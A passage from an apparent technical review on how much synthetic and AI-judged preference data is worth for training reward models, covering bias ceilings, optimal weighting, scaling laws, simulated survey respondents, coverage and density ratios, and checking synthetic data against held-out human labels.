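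They used ten of these trajectories per task to fine-tune an existing reward model, which then guided the training of a real robot. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in at least 60% of trials, compared with 40% before the reward model was fine-tuned. Failures that a person had acted out with the real arm raised the figure to 73% but took far more work. With 25 or 30 simulated trajectories per task, the reward model judged recorded behaviour less accurately than it had without any. Longer training may be partly responsible, since training time increased with the amount of data. The model may also have learned quirks of how the failures were made. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises this possibility about artificial failures in general.

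### Do people agree with the intended order?

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, checked constructed pairs against human judgement. Four annotators first compared tutors' replies to pupils' maths mistakes and agreed on what made a reply good. Factual accuracy came first, followed by identifying the mistake and then guiding the pupil step by step, with clarity last.

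Claude Sonnet 4 then improved weak replies and made good ones worse, often changing one quality at a time. This adapted the method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), where a stronger model makes small improvements to a weaker model's answer. The training set contained 11,346 pairs.

Two annotators each checked about 126 constructed pairs and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases. When language models judged pairs of existing replies, they agreed with people only 58% to 66% of the time. The second test was harder, because most of the existing pairs were close calls, while the constructed pairs were built to differ. The annotators also seem to have known the intended order when they checked it.

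Despite this high agreement, reward models trained only on the constructed pairs predicted people's choices between existing replies 68% to 69% of the time on a test of 414 pairs. Models trained on 2,979 pairs ranked by a formula from earlier human ratings did about equally well. Combining the two datasets made little difference.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 74% when Petukhova and Kochmar added only the 833 pairs in which the revised reply was better at identifying the mistake. The two larger models gained at most one point from the same pairs. The researchers tried each group of constructed pairs in turn and picked the best results on the test set, so the 74% is probably somewhat too high.

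One of their examples suggests why a reward model can learn so little about people's choices from labels that people nearly always accept. A pupil had got 6 × 9 + 2 wrong. One tutor explained that multiplication comes before addition, while another asked what the pupil's first step had been. The explanation did more to identify the mistake, but the annotators preferred the question because it let the pupil work out the problem. Pairs that differ in only one quality can teach a reward model that identifying mistakes is good and that guiding questions are good. They don't show which matters more when each reply has only one of these qualities, so people still have to compare such replies.

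## How many real labels is a synthetic dataset worth?

In the tutoring experiment, 11,346 synthetic pairs trained reward models about as well as 2,979 pairs ranked from human ratings, a ratio of nearly four to one. That ratio would not hold if the developer generated another million pairs. The *effective sample size* of a synthetic dataset is the number of real labels that would give the same accuracy. As the dataset grows, its effective sample size increases more and more slowly, usually up to a limit.

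### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) explain the ceiling in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* using a simple learning problem, estimating averages. They call any cheap substitute for real data *surrogate data*, whether it comes from a generator or a different population.

Suppose a learner wants to know how much people value each of d qualities in an answer. Each real label gives a noisy reading of all d values, with a noise variance of 1 per value. A synthetic label is just as noisy, but its readings scatter around slightly wrong values because the generator is biased. Let b² be the squared bias, averaged over the d values. If the learner takes the plain average of n real labels and m synthetic ones, the expected squared error per value is

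(m/(n + m))² b² + 1/(n + m)

The second term is the *variance*, the error from chance in the readings. As synthetic labels accumulate, it shrinks towards zero, while the first term, which comes from the bias, grows towards b². The total error therefore approaches b², as it would with no real labels.

To avoid this, the learner can average the two kinds of label separately, then give the synthetic average a weight α and the real one 1 − α. The error becomes

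α²b² + α²/m + (1 − α)²/n

and is smallest when α = (1/n) / (b² + 1/m + 1/n). A large bias makes this weight small. At the best weight, the error is that of the real labels alone, 1/n, multiplied by

(b² + 1/m) / (b² + 1/m + 1/n)

This fraction is always below 1, so however bad the generator is, the best weighting never does worse than real data alone.

### An exchange rate with a ceiling

Rearranging the result of Jain and colleagues gives an exchange rate. The reciprocal of the smallest error is

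n + m/(1 + b²m)

For a learner with n real labels, m synthetic labels are worth another m/(1 + b²m) real ones, whatever the value of n. As m grows, their worth approaches a ceiling of 1/b².

If b = 0.05, the ceiling is 400 real labels, and 10,000 synthetic labels are worth about 385. That bias is not large. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a single person's choice has a standard deviation of 0.49, so a judge with b = 0.05 might estimate the share at about 62.5%.

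Each entry in the table is the number of real labels that would give a learner the same error as 1,000 real labels plus synthetic ones with this bias.

| Synthetic labels added | Plain average | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 1,111 | 1,154 |
| 1,000 | 889 | 1,286 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 1,385 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 1,400 |

If all labels are weighted equally, adding 10,000 synthetic labels removes more than half the value of the real ones. The best weight for the synthetic labels is 28%, although they make up 91% of the data.

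*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) works out how much synthetic data to add when a linear model pools real and synthetic data without weights. The best amount can be zero, finite or unlimited. In the example above, the paper's formula gives 250 synthetic labels for a learner with 1,000 real ones. With 200 real labels or fewer, the variance is so large that adding more synthetic labels always helps. The best amount is zero if the bias is large and the synthetic noise has more than twice the variance of the real noise.

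The bias can also differ between kinds of cases. Ba and colleagues prove that when the real data contain no information about one kind, the learner cannot distinguish what people want from the generator's error. For example, if none of the real labels are about medical advice, any value of b for medical advice fits the data equally well.

### When to stop buying

The exchange rate also gives the point at which synthetic labels stop being a bargain. When a learner already has m of them, one more is worth 1/(1 + b²m)² of a real label. It pays to keep buying until that fraction equals the synthetic price divided by the real one, which happens when

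1 + b²m = √(real price / synthetic price)

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that helpfulness data costs $1.30 per human label and $0.0102 per synthetic label, a ratio of about 127, whose square root is about 11.3. With b = 0.05, the developer should stop at about 4,100 synthetic labels, which cost about $42 and are worth about 365 human labels costing $474. Beyond that point, each extra dollar improves accuracy more if the developer spends it on human labels.

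At these prices, the stopping point comes at 91% of the ceiling, whatever the bias is. Unlimited further spending on the same generator could therefore increase the dataset's worth by less than a tenth. Halving the bias would quadruple the ceiling, from 400 real labels to 1,600, so money is usually better spent on a better generator or judge than on a larger dataset. If each synthetic label is less noisy, the learner needs fewer synthetic labels to approach the ceiling, but the ceiling stays the same.

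This is a toy model of preference learning. It leaves out that a comparison isn't a direct reading of a value, and that a reward model has to generalise to answers nobody has labelled. The ceiling is consistent with the early levelling-off that Banerjee and colleagues observed, but it can't explain why one of their models got worse with more synthetic data. In the toy model, a learner that uses only synthetic labels has an error of b² + 1/m, which falls as m grows.

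### Choosing the weight without knowing the bias

The best weight depends on the bias b, which the learner doesn't know and needs real labels to measure. The average of n labels has a standard error of 1/√n, so detecting a bias of 0.05 in a single value takes at least 400 real labels, which is the most the synthetic data could replace.

The problem gets easier when the learner estimates many values at once. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein discovered that, with three or more averages and normally distributed noise, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount reduces their total expected error. This is called *Stein's paradox* because the point can be unrelated to the quantities being estimated. Jain and colleagues recognise weighted training as the same procedure, which pulls the estimates towards the synthetic average.

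The classic rule for the amount, the James–Stein estimator, sets the weight at

α = (d − 2) / (nD²)

where D² is the total squared distance between the real and synthetic averages. For d = 2 the weight is zero, which is why the method needs at least three values. With 1,000 values, 1,000 real labels and 10,000 synthetic ones with b = 0.05, D² would come out close to 3.6. The rule would then give a weight of about 0.277, almost exactly the ideal one, without anyone having told the learner the bias.

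An improvement from synthetic data does not prove that the data contained information about what people want. In one simulation, Jain and colleagues made the surrogate relationship as unrelated to the real one as possible, and adding the surrogate data still reduced the error. They had used almost no ordinary regularisation, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero to stop it from fitting noise. The surrogate data may have had the same effect, because pulling the parameters towards any point can reduce the fitting of noise. A fair test of synthetic data should therefore include a well-regularised model trained on the real labels alone.

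For models more complicated than an average, Jain and colleagues recommend training with several weights and choosing the one that does best on held-out real data. The weight doesn't have to be exact. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting for opinion surveys and shows that synthetic data still helps when it is counted as up to twice as many real answers as it is truly worth. When it is counted as three times as many, the squared error is at most 12.5% higher than with the real answers alone.

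Training first on synthetic data and then on real data can also avoid the problem. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that training on a mixture leaves an error that never vanishes and may affect larger models more. Two-stage training doesn't leave this lasting error, and good synthetic data gives the second stage a better starting point. The analysis gives an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that two-stage training always beats training on real data alone.

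### Predicting the gain from small pilot runs

Jain and colleagues prove that the reciprocals of the errors also add up, approximately, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, so the exchange rate holds for these models as well as for averages. They normally include a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but not a large neural network, because its error tends to fall more slowly than 1/n.

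For such cases they propose a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts error from the amount of data. Let E(n) be the avoidable error of a model trained on n real examples, meaning its error beyond the lowest achievable level. Let S(m) be the same for a model trained on m surrogate examples and tested on real ones, and let S∞ be the level that S(m) approaches as m grows. The avoidable error of a model trained on both is then approximately

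α²S∞ + [α²(S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²E(n)^(1/β)]^β

The exponent β describes how fast real data reduces the error, with E(n) proportional to n^−β. When β = 1, the formula has the same form as the one for averages. A developer can fit it as follows:

1. Train models on real datasets of several sizes, measure their errors on held-out real data, and fit the curve A + Bn^−β. This gives β and the lowest achievable error, A.
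2. Do the same with models trained only on surrogate data, still testing them on real data. The level at which this curve flattens out, minus A, is S∞.
3. For any planned n and m, find the weight α that makes the predicted error smallest.

The developer can then read off how many surrogate examples would reach a target error before paying for them.

Jain and colleagues tested the law by training a small neural network to tell positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate data. From the fitted curves, they estimated that the lowest achievable error was 14.5%, and that unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews alone would give an error of 24%. Weighted mixtures did better than either source alone, and the law predicted reasonably well how the error changed with the weight. Without weights, adding more surrogate reviews sometimes increased the error.

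The fitted β was 0.37, so halving the avoidable error takes about 6.5 times as many real reviews. Suppose a model trained only on real reviews has an avoidable error of 9.5 percentage points, the same as unlimited surrogate reviews would give. Under the law, the best mixture of the two would lower the error to 8.0 points, which would otherwise take about 58% more real reviews. In the toy model, the mixture would be worth 100% more real examples in the same situation. The surrogate data's worth also depends on how many real examples there are, so a developer can't calculate it once and add the same figure to any dataset.

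Another experiment comes closer to using an AI judge. The real data were photographs in ten categories, and the surrogate photographs came from a dataset that shared none of those categories. A separate network, trained on 10,000 of the real photographs, gave each surrogate photograph one of the ten labels. With surrogate data alone, the error would level off at about 20%, but the law again accurately predicted the results of mixing real and surrogate data. The surrogate labels probably passed on some of what the labelling network had learned from the real labels.

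The law is approximate because it uses one exponent for both kinds of data, although their exponents often differ somewhat. Fitting it also takes enough real labels to train models at several sizes. None of these experiments used preference comparisons.

### How many people is a language model worth?

Opinion surveys offer a more direct way to measure the ceiling, because hundreds or thousands of people have answered each question. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, asked how many simulated answers a researcher should collect. They use old questions with known human answers and have a language model answer each one many times, each time in the role of a different person. For each number k, they compute a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average, from the first k simulated answers to each question. They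 then check whether the interval contains the average human answer. They choose the largest k for which the intervals rarely miss, both at k and at every smaller number.

For intervals that should miss the true value at most 5% of the time, the method allows only 2.5% observed misses, because the "real" average it checks them against is an estimate from a sample. When an interval lies entirely above the true value, the sample average has only about an even chance of falling below the true value, where it would also be outside the interval. If it falls above the true value, it may land inside the interval, and the miss goes unobserved. The observed misses could therefore be as few as half the true ones.

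Collecting too many simulated answers gives false precision. In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes, but 60% of the language model's simulated answers are yes. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the interval excludes the true value. With 10,000, a standard 95% interval would run from 59% to 61%, centred 20 points too high.

Huang and colleagues suggest imagining that the model contains a hidden panel of real people and picks one at random to answer each query. Asking a million times measures the panel's average very precisely but adds nobody to the panel. They show that the chosen k, after a correction for having widened the intervals, estimates the size of this panel. Like the ceiling of 1/b², the panel's size falls as the squared bias, measured in units of the answers' variance, rises.

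Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o had the largest panel on 385 opinion questions, at about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, every panel had about 20 people or fewer.

Bang and colleagues measured newer models more simply, dividing the variance of one person's answer by the simulator's average squared error, which again gives 1/b². On 961 questions from older surveys, each of sixteen models was worth between 6 and 23 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth the most. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. These newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the simulators do better. The figures do not show that newer models are worse than GPT-4o, because Huang and colleagues estimated the average score for each opinion question,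 while Bang and colleagues estimated the share of people choosing each option.

The exchange rate held on surveys that weren't used to set the weights. Adding a combination of simulators worth about 25 respondents to 100 real respondents should be equivalent to having about 125, and the measured figure was 123. With only 5 real respondents, the predicted figure was about 30 and the measured figure was 29.

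Combining several models barely raises the ceiling, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Together, the sixteen models were worth 25 respondents, but they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been uncorrelated. Averaging two equally good models whose errors have correlation ρ multiplies the worth of one by 2/(1 + ρ), which is only 1.11 when ρ = 0.8. Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they are right. When the best simulator missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

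The number of real labels a synthetic dataset is worth is an average over many questions and can be badly wrong for any one of them. Half of the best simulator's squared error came from the tenth of questions on which it did worst. Even this simulator was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, whose populations are less well represented online.

The maximum number of real labels a synthetic preference dataset can be worth depends mostly on errors that repeat from pair to pair, such as a judge's consistent preference for long answers. If errors on different pairs were unrelated, a reward model trained on thousands of pairs would average them out. A simulator worth 20 people would then be more than good enough, since each pair often gets between one and five human judgements.

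In surveys, many of a model's errors repeat from one question to another. When Bang and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.2 the real results for half of a survey's questions, the value of its predictions for the other half rose from 31 respondents to about 51. For the strongest models, the gain was more than fivefold on questions that belonged to a series, such as ratings of several politicians, in which they had already seen one of the results. A model can use the known result to correct an error shared by its predictions for the related questions.

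### The best share of synthetic data

Developers often choose the share of synthetic data in a dataset rather than its weight. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, predict that test error is U-shaped in the synthetic share, falling at first and then rising as bias becomes the main source of error. Their analysis assumes that the synthetic data's weight equals its share of the dataset, and it ignores the noise in that data, as if the supply were unlimited. The general version also requires a smooth loss and a generator that is already close to reality. The U-shape is in an upper bound on the error, so the theory suggests a best share but doesn't prove that the error itself follows the curve.

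In the simplest version of the theory, the best amount of synthetic data grows more slowly than the amount of real data. With ten times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data is only about six times as large, so its share of the total is smaller.

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model to find multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They started with 100 real scans and added between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. The error was lowest with about twice as much synthetic data as real. When they stopped the image generator early, which made its scans noisier and less realistic, the U-shaped error curve became sharper. The generator had learned from many scans outside the 100, so it could add information that the small training set lacked.

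They recommend one to two synthetic examples for each real one. Their formula is harder to apply than this rule. For the brain scans, it gave a best ratio of 1.96 from the raw pixel values, but 0.12 after they rescaled the images in a standard way.

The U-shape is consistent with the finding that more surrogate data always helps at the best weight. It appears when the weight rises automatically with the share of surrogate data, as in the plain-average column of the table. A developer who can adjust the weight separately doesn't need to discard synthetic data that has already been generated.

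Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, found that a similar mixture worked best for a very different task, classifying patents using a set of 64 labels. With the total number of training examples fixed, the best mixture was 20–30% real and 70–80% synthetic text. Training on synthetic text alone did very badly.

Their experiment also shows how easily a developer can overestimate what synthetic data is worth. With only 165 real patents, the classifier scored 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding synthetic patents raised the score to 0.702, but repeating the real patents until the dataset was equally large raised it to 0.678. Only 0.024 of the 0.582 improvement therefore depended on the synthetic text being new. The rest probably came from training for longer, since the original run had at most about 110 training updates.

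## When does a model trained on generated data hold up on the real system?

A synthetic dataset can raise a model's average accuracy and still leave it badly wrong about one kind of case. For the model to be reliable on the real system, the data has to meet two separate conditions:

- **Coverage:** the generator produces every kind of case that the real system produces, often enough for the model to learn it.
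- **A shared label rule:** for any given case, each label is as likely as it would be if it came from the real system.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. The world model built from a careful driver's recordings lacks coverage, even if people label its clips perfectly. An AI judge that is given every answer real users receive may still get many labels wrong if it rewards length and the users don't.

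### The right cases with the wrong labels

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels in a setting where coverage could not be the problem. Users of a website uploaded data with a question, two AI models each wrote a full report, and the user chose the better one without knowing which model had written it. Three AI judges then labeled 500 of these pairs.

Each judge agreed with the users on 66% or 67% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since only one person voted on each pair. But noise would pull the users' choices towards an even split, so it doesn't explain why they picked the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct one 68% to 78% of the time, while the users did so only 41% of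 the time. With so few pairs, the users' true rate could be from about 25% to 58%, which is still below the judges' rates.

A developer who cares most about correctness may prefer the judges' labels, but a reward model trained on them would still predict these users' choices poorly.

The mismatch can also vary greatly between kinds of cases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that people and AI judges agreed on about 70% of pairs from three general datasets. On Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the academic forum, users tended to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. Reddit scores are a questionable measure of quality, so GPT-5.1 may have been the better judge of the advice.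 But a developer who had checked its labels only on general conversation would not have expected it to disagree with Reddit users so often.

### Enough of every real case

Suppose questions about medication make up 10% of real cases but only 0.5% of generated ones. Collecting 100 of them takes about 1,000 real draws or 20,000 generated ones. This factor of 20 is the *density ratio*, the probability of a case in the real system divided by its probability under the generator. If the generator never produces such questions, the ratio is infinite and no number of draws is enough.

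Generating data can still be cheaper at a density ratio of 20. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated for helpfulness data, 20,000 synthetic comparisons cost $204 and 1,000 human ones cost $1,300. Synthetic data remains the cheaper source of a given type of case until the density ratio for that type exceeds the price ratio, which was about 127. A developer who knows that medication questions are underrepresented can also ask the generator for more of them, so unnoticed gaps are more dangerous.

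Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study a model that sorts cases into two classes, and assume that synthetic labels follow the same rule as real ones. They prove that if the density ratio has an upper limit, the guarantee for the model's *excess error* on real cases (its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier) improves with more synthetic data at the same rate as it would with more real data.

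The model's average loss on real cases is at most its average loss on generated cases times the largest density ratio. If no case is more than 20 times as common in the real data as in the generated data, each mistake counts at most 20 times as much toward the real average as toward the generated one.

"The same rate" leaves out a constant factor. In the proof, a ratio of 20 multiplies the bound on excess error by √20, or about 4.5. The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so cancelling that factor takes 400 times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the simple count of 20 times as many draws is probably a better guide to practice. If the ratio has no upper limit but the average of its square under the generator is finite, a weaker guarantee holds, and halving the bound takes 256 times as much data instead of 16 times. These figures assume the model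 can represent the true label rule; otherwise, some error remains however much data there is.

To test the theorem, Odunlami and colleagues generated points throughout a disk, while the real points lay only on a ring inside it. They trained 100 small neural networks on each kind of data. Both groups improved at a similar speed, but with few examples, results varied much more among the networks trained on synthetic data, because chance determined how many generated points fell on the ring. They therefore recommend training on many more examples when the data is synthetic.

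A bounded density ratio is also a standard assumption in theories of learning from human feedback, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026). The assumption is hard to confirm in practice because nobody can calculate the probability of a real conversation or photograph.

### When some real cases never appear

If medication questions make up 10% of real cases and the generator never produces them, a model that gets only those questions wrong will score perfectly on synthetic data but have a 10% error rate on real cases. If the generator missed all the real cases, a model with a perfect synthetic score could be wrong on every real one.

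Odunlami and colleagues prove that such a model exists whenever the type of model is flexible enough to approximate this pattern. A good model and the bad one give the same answers on all the generated data, so no amount of synthetic training or testing can tell them apart. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the bad one. Whether it does depends on factors such as the network's design, starting point and training algorithm.

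Real cases that the generator never produces can look very similar to ones it does. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If real cases lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and generated ones at 1.001, 2.001 and 3.001, all equally often, the distance is only 0.001. Yet the generator never produces a real case, so a sufficiently flexible model could be right at every generated point and wrong at every real one. Small differences can also matter to people. Answers recommending 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug are almost identical as text, but the second could be fatal.

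Limits on how abruptly things change restore a guarantee. A model's *log-odds* for a case are positive when it favours one class and negative when it favours the other. Suppose the model's log-odds f can change by at most L per unit of distance, and the true log-odds f* by at most L*. Around any generated case that the model gets right, it is also right about every case closer than

r = min(|f| / L, |f*| / L*)

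because neither set of log-odds has room to change sign. For example, if f = 2, f* = 1 and both limits are 4, the model is right about everything within 0.25. The excess error on real cases is then at most the probability that a real case lies outside all these safe zones. When such limits hold, a small Wasserstein distance also gives a guarantee.

This is hard to rely on. In the drug example, one extra zero turns a good answer into a dangerous one, so L* is large and the safe zone is tiny. Developers also don't know L*, since it describes the label rule they are trying to learn. They can limit how quickly the model's output changes with its input, but a model whose output changes too slowly may not fit the labels.

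Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, derive a bound that depends on how differently the trained model responds to real and generated cases in the same region. A model can hold up on real data that is very different from the generated data if it responds to both alike and has a low error on the generated data. For instance, unrealistic fur in generated images would not affect an image classifier that ignored texture. However, the method needs some real examples, and the bound compares the model's responses only in regions that contain them.

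### The worst case and the usual one

Odunlami and colleagues also looked for the worst case in realistic images. They took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a model caption each one, and gave the captions to four image generators. Three generators each recreated the whole set and the fourth made 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200.

The researchers then deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on correctly labelled generated images and real images with inverted labels. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. If the real and generated images had overlapped substantially, the two sets of labels would have conflicted and the classifier could not have fitted both. The result shows only that such a classifier can exist. No developer would invert the real labels, and the researchers say that ordinary training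 would almost certainly never produce such a model.

For the usual case, they trained networks with 90 different designs on generated images alone. Networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For the generator with the strongest relationship, error on generated images explained 92% of the variation in error on real images. Tests on generated images can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but the two errors may not be equal even when they are strongly correlated. The set-up was also favourable, because each caption came from a real photograph. A generator that isn't given such captions could leave out whole kinds of scene.

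How much a gap between real and generated data matters depends on where it is. In another experiment, the researchers started with identical real and generated disks, each divided into two classes by a horizontal line, and gradually moved the generated disk away. When they moved it sideways, it still contained both classes, and the typical network did much better than chance even after the disks no longer overlapped. When they moved it upwards, one class disappeared from the training data and performance quickly fell to chance. At one point during the upward shift, the best networks were still as accurate as possible while the worst did no better than chance.

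Models trained on generated text can do much worse than those trained on human text, yet still be far from the theoretical worst case. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained the same kind of network on equal amounts of generated and human text, then tested both versions on human text. The ranges cover the language models that generated the data.

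| Task | Score with generated data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 38–43 | 58 |
| Emotions in Twitter posts | 26–41 | 59 |
| Parts of speech | 72–82 | 93 |
| Grammatical structure of sentences | 9–25 | 93 |

The generators were fairly small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and wrote both the text and the labels, so the scores reflect failures in both. For sentiment and emotions, most generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones, which suggests they contained too few difficult cases. For grammatical structure, the labels were clearly a problem, because the generators often failed to produce a valid analysis of their own sentences.

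The worst case therefore poorly predicts the result of training, but it shows that a model with a good synthetic score can still fail seriously. The usual correlation can also fail to hold. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for predicting a model's performance on shifted data, found that these methods fail when groups within the data have strong misleading correlations, such as a background that usually appears with one label.

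### From single cases to comparisons

The theorems are about classification, but a comparison can be treated as classification, where the case is a prompt with two answers and the label is the answer the person prefers. Coverage then applies to pairs of answers, which is more demanding than covering each answer separately.

Suppose 10% of real answers express doubt, compared with 0.5% of generated ones, and each pair contains two independently drawn answers. Both answers then express doubt in 1% of real pairs and 0.0025% of generated ones, a density ratio of 20 × 20 = 400. Getting 100 such pairs takes 10,000 real draws or four million generated ones. At the earlier prices, the real draws cost $13,000 and the generated ones about $41,000.

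A reward model can work with less than this because it gives each answer a single score. If it learns that A beats B and B beats C, it can predict that A beats C without seeing that pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the property that makes this possible *connectivity*. It measures how much two reward models that differ on the test cases must also differ on the training pairs. Lower connectivity gives a weaker guarantee on the reward model's error.

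Connectivity is zero if the training data contains two groups of answers but no comparisons between them. A flexible reward model could add 5 to every score in one group without changing any prediction on the training pairs, but the change could reverse its predictions for pairs with one answer from each group. Constructed pairs are at particular risk of this. If every program is paired only with its own damaged copy, no pair directly compares two different programs. The reward model may still generalise from features the programs share, but training on this data won't correct it if it generalises badly.

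Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity for four real datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Anthropic's dataset | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |

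The two datasets with low connectivity, both of which emphasise safety, did worst. SHP had the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to smaller reward differences within its pairs. The datasets also follow different labelling rules, so connectivity can't explain all the variation. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so accuracy doesn't directly measure how well the models predict people's choices.

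### Checking the data before relying on it

Coverage tests are the easiest check to run because they need real cases but no human labels. One popular score is the share of real cases that have at least one generated case nearby. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that a few generated cases can cover a region where real cases are common. If medication questions make up 10% of real cases but only 0.5% of generated ones, this score could still be close to 100%. *CADMA* (2026) argues that scores based on distance can systematically overestimate coverage. In *Position* (2025), Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar put six pairs of quality and coverage measures through 14 simple tests, such as removing nine of ten clusters from the generated data, and every measure failed many of them.

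Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish real cases from generated ones. Perfect separation is possible only if the two distributions don't overlap. Odunlami and colleagues' classifier separated real and generated images almost perfectly, even though many of the generated images looked photorealistic to people. That result suggests that the guarantee for bounded density ratios doesn't apply to those images. A model trained on the generated images could still work on real ones, because the classifier may have used details that are irrelevant to the label.

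Low classifier accuracy can be falsely reassuring, because the generated data may still omit a whole type of case. Suppose medication questions make up 10% of real cases and the generator omits them but is otherwise perfect. If the classifier sees equal numbers of real and generated cases, the best strategy is to call every medication question real and everything else generated. This correctly labels 10% of the real cases and all of the generated ones, for an average of 55%, which looks close to guessing. The predictions for individual cases are more informative. If 0.5% of generated cases were medication questions, an ideal classifier would give each one a 95% chance of being real, or odds of 20 to 1, which equals the density ratio.

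No coverage test can reveal wrong labels. To find them, a developer needs a *held-out set* of real cases with real labels that are not used to train the model or choose its settings. At $1.30 each, 400 human comparisons cost $520 and are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about four percentage points. If the model does much worse on them than on synthetic data, the developer can have the AI judge label the same 400 pairs. If the judge's labels differ systematically from the human labels, the label rule is the likely problem. If they match but the reward model gets the pairs wrong, the training data probably lacked such cases or the model didn't learn them.

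*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with individual people on 62% to 78% of pairs about engineering, while the people agreed with each other on 69% on average. Similar rates don't prove that the judge follows the same rule as the people, because its disagreements may come from bias and theirs from noise. Combining several people's votes into one label can hide such bias, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that it often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people. Each person's answer is therefore worth keeping.

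A held-out set can also miss rare cases. If a type of case occurs once in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how generated cases can supplement a small real test set. The resulting estimates depend on the generator's quality, so they are least reliable for cases the generator handles badly.

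Measuring error separately for each type of case reveals failures that are hard to see in an average. If a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly but only 30% of medication questions, and medication questions make up a tenth of the total, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. A random sample of 400 questions would contain only about 40 on medication, which would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 30% figure. Sampling 200 ordinary and 200 medication questions would reduce that margin to about six points, and the developer could still calculate overall accuracy by weighting the two results 90 to 10.

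This works only for types that somebody has thought to measure. Wedgwood and colleagues offer a way to find others. They trained a small network to summarise the differences between paired answers as 32 features, then had a language model describe each one. Eighteen descriptions passed a test on new pairs, including a preference for concrete, measurable processes over flexibility, which the AI judges had and people did not. A developer could use such features to decide which real comparisons to collect next, though the network can't learn a feature from cases missing from its data.

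Even a thorough test covers only the cases the real system produced when the developer collected them. Training an agent changes its behaviour, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that a reward model's errors can matter much more when the agent moves into situations that were rare in the reward model's training data. The developer therefore needs to add new comparisons of the agent's behaviour to the held-out set as training proceeds.

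## How should a few real labels be combined with many synthetic ones?

The simplest way to combine human and synthetic pairs is to train on both in one dataset. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with a budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. For helpfulness, synthetic pairs were so cheap that they outnumbered human ones in every mixture. A 95/5 split paid for 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and a 99/1 split paid for 9,900 and about 12,700.

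The mixture's average win rate was nearly always below that of the better pure source, and sometimes below both. Llama's win rate on summaries was 0.52 to 0.56 with the mixtures, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for synthetic data alone. The comparison slightly favoured pure synthetic data, because it used that source's best result at any budget. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing may dilute whichever source is better.

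This experiment tested only plain pooling, in which every pair counts equally. A learner could instead weight human and AI labels differently, as in the exchange-rate calculation, or use the human labels to measure and remove the AI judge's error.

### Subtracting the judge's error

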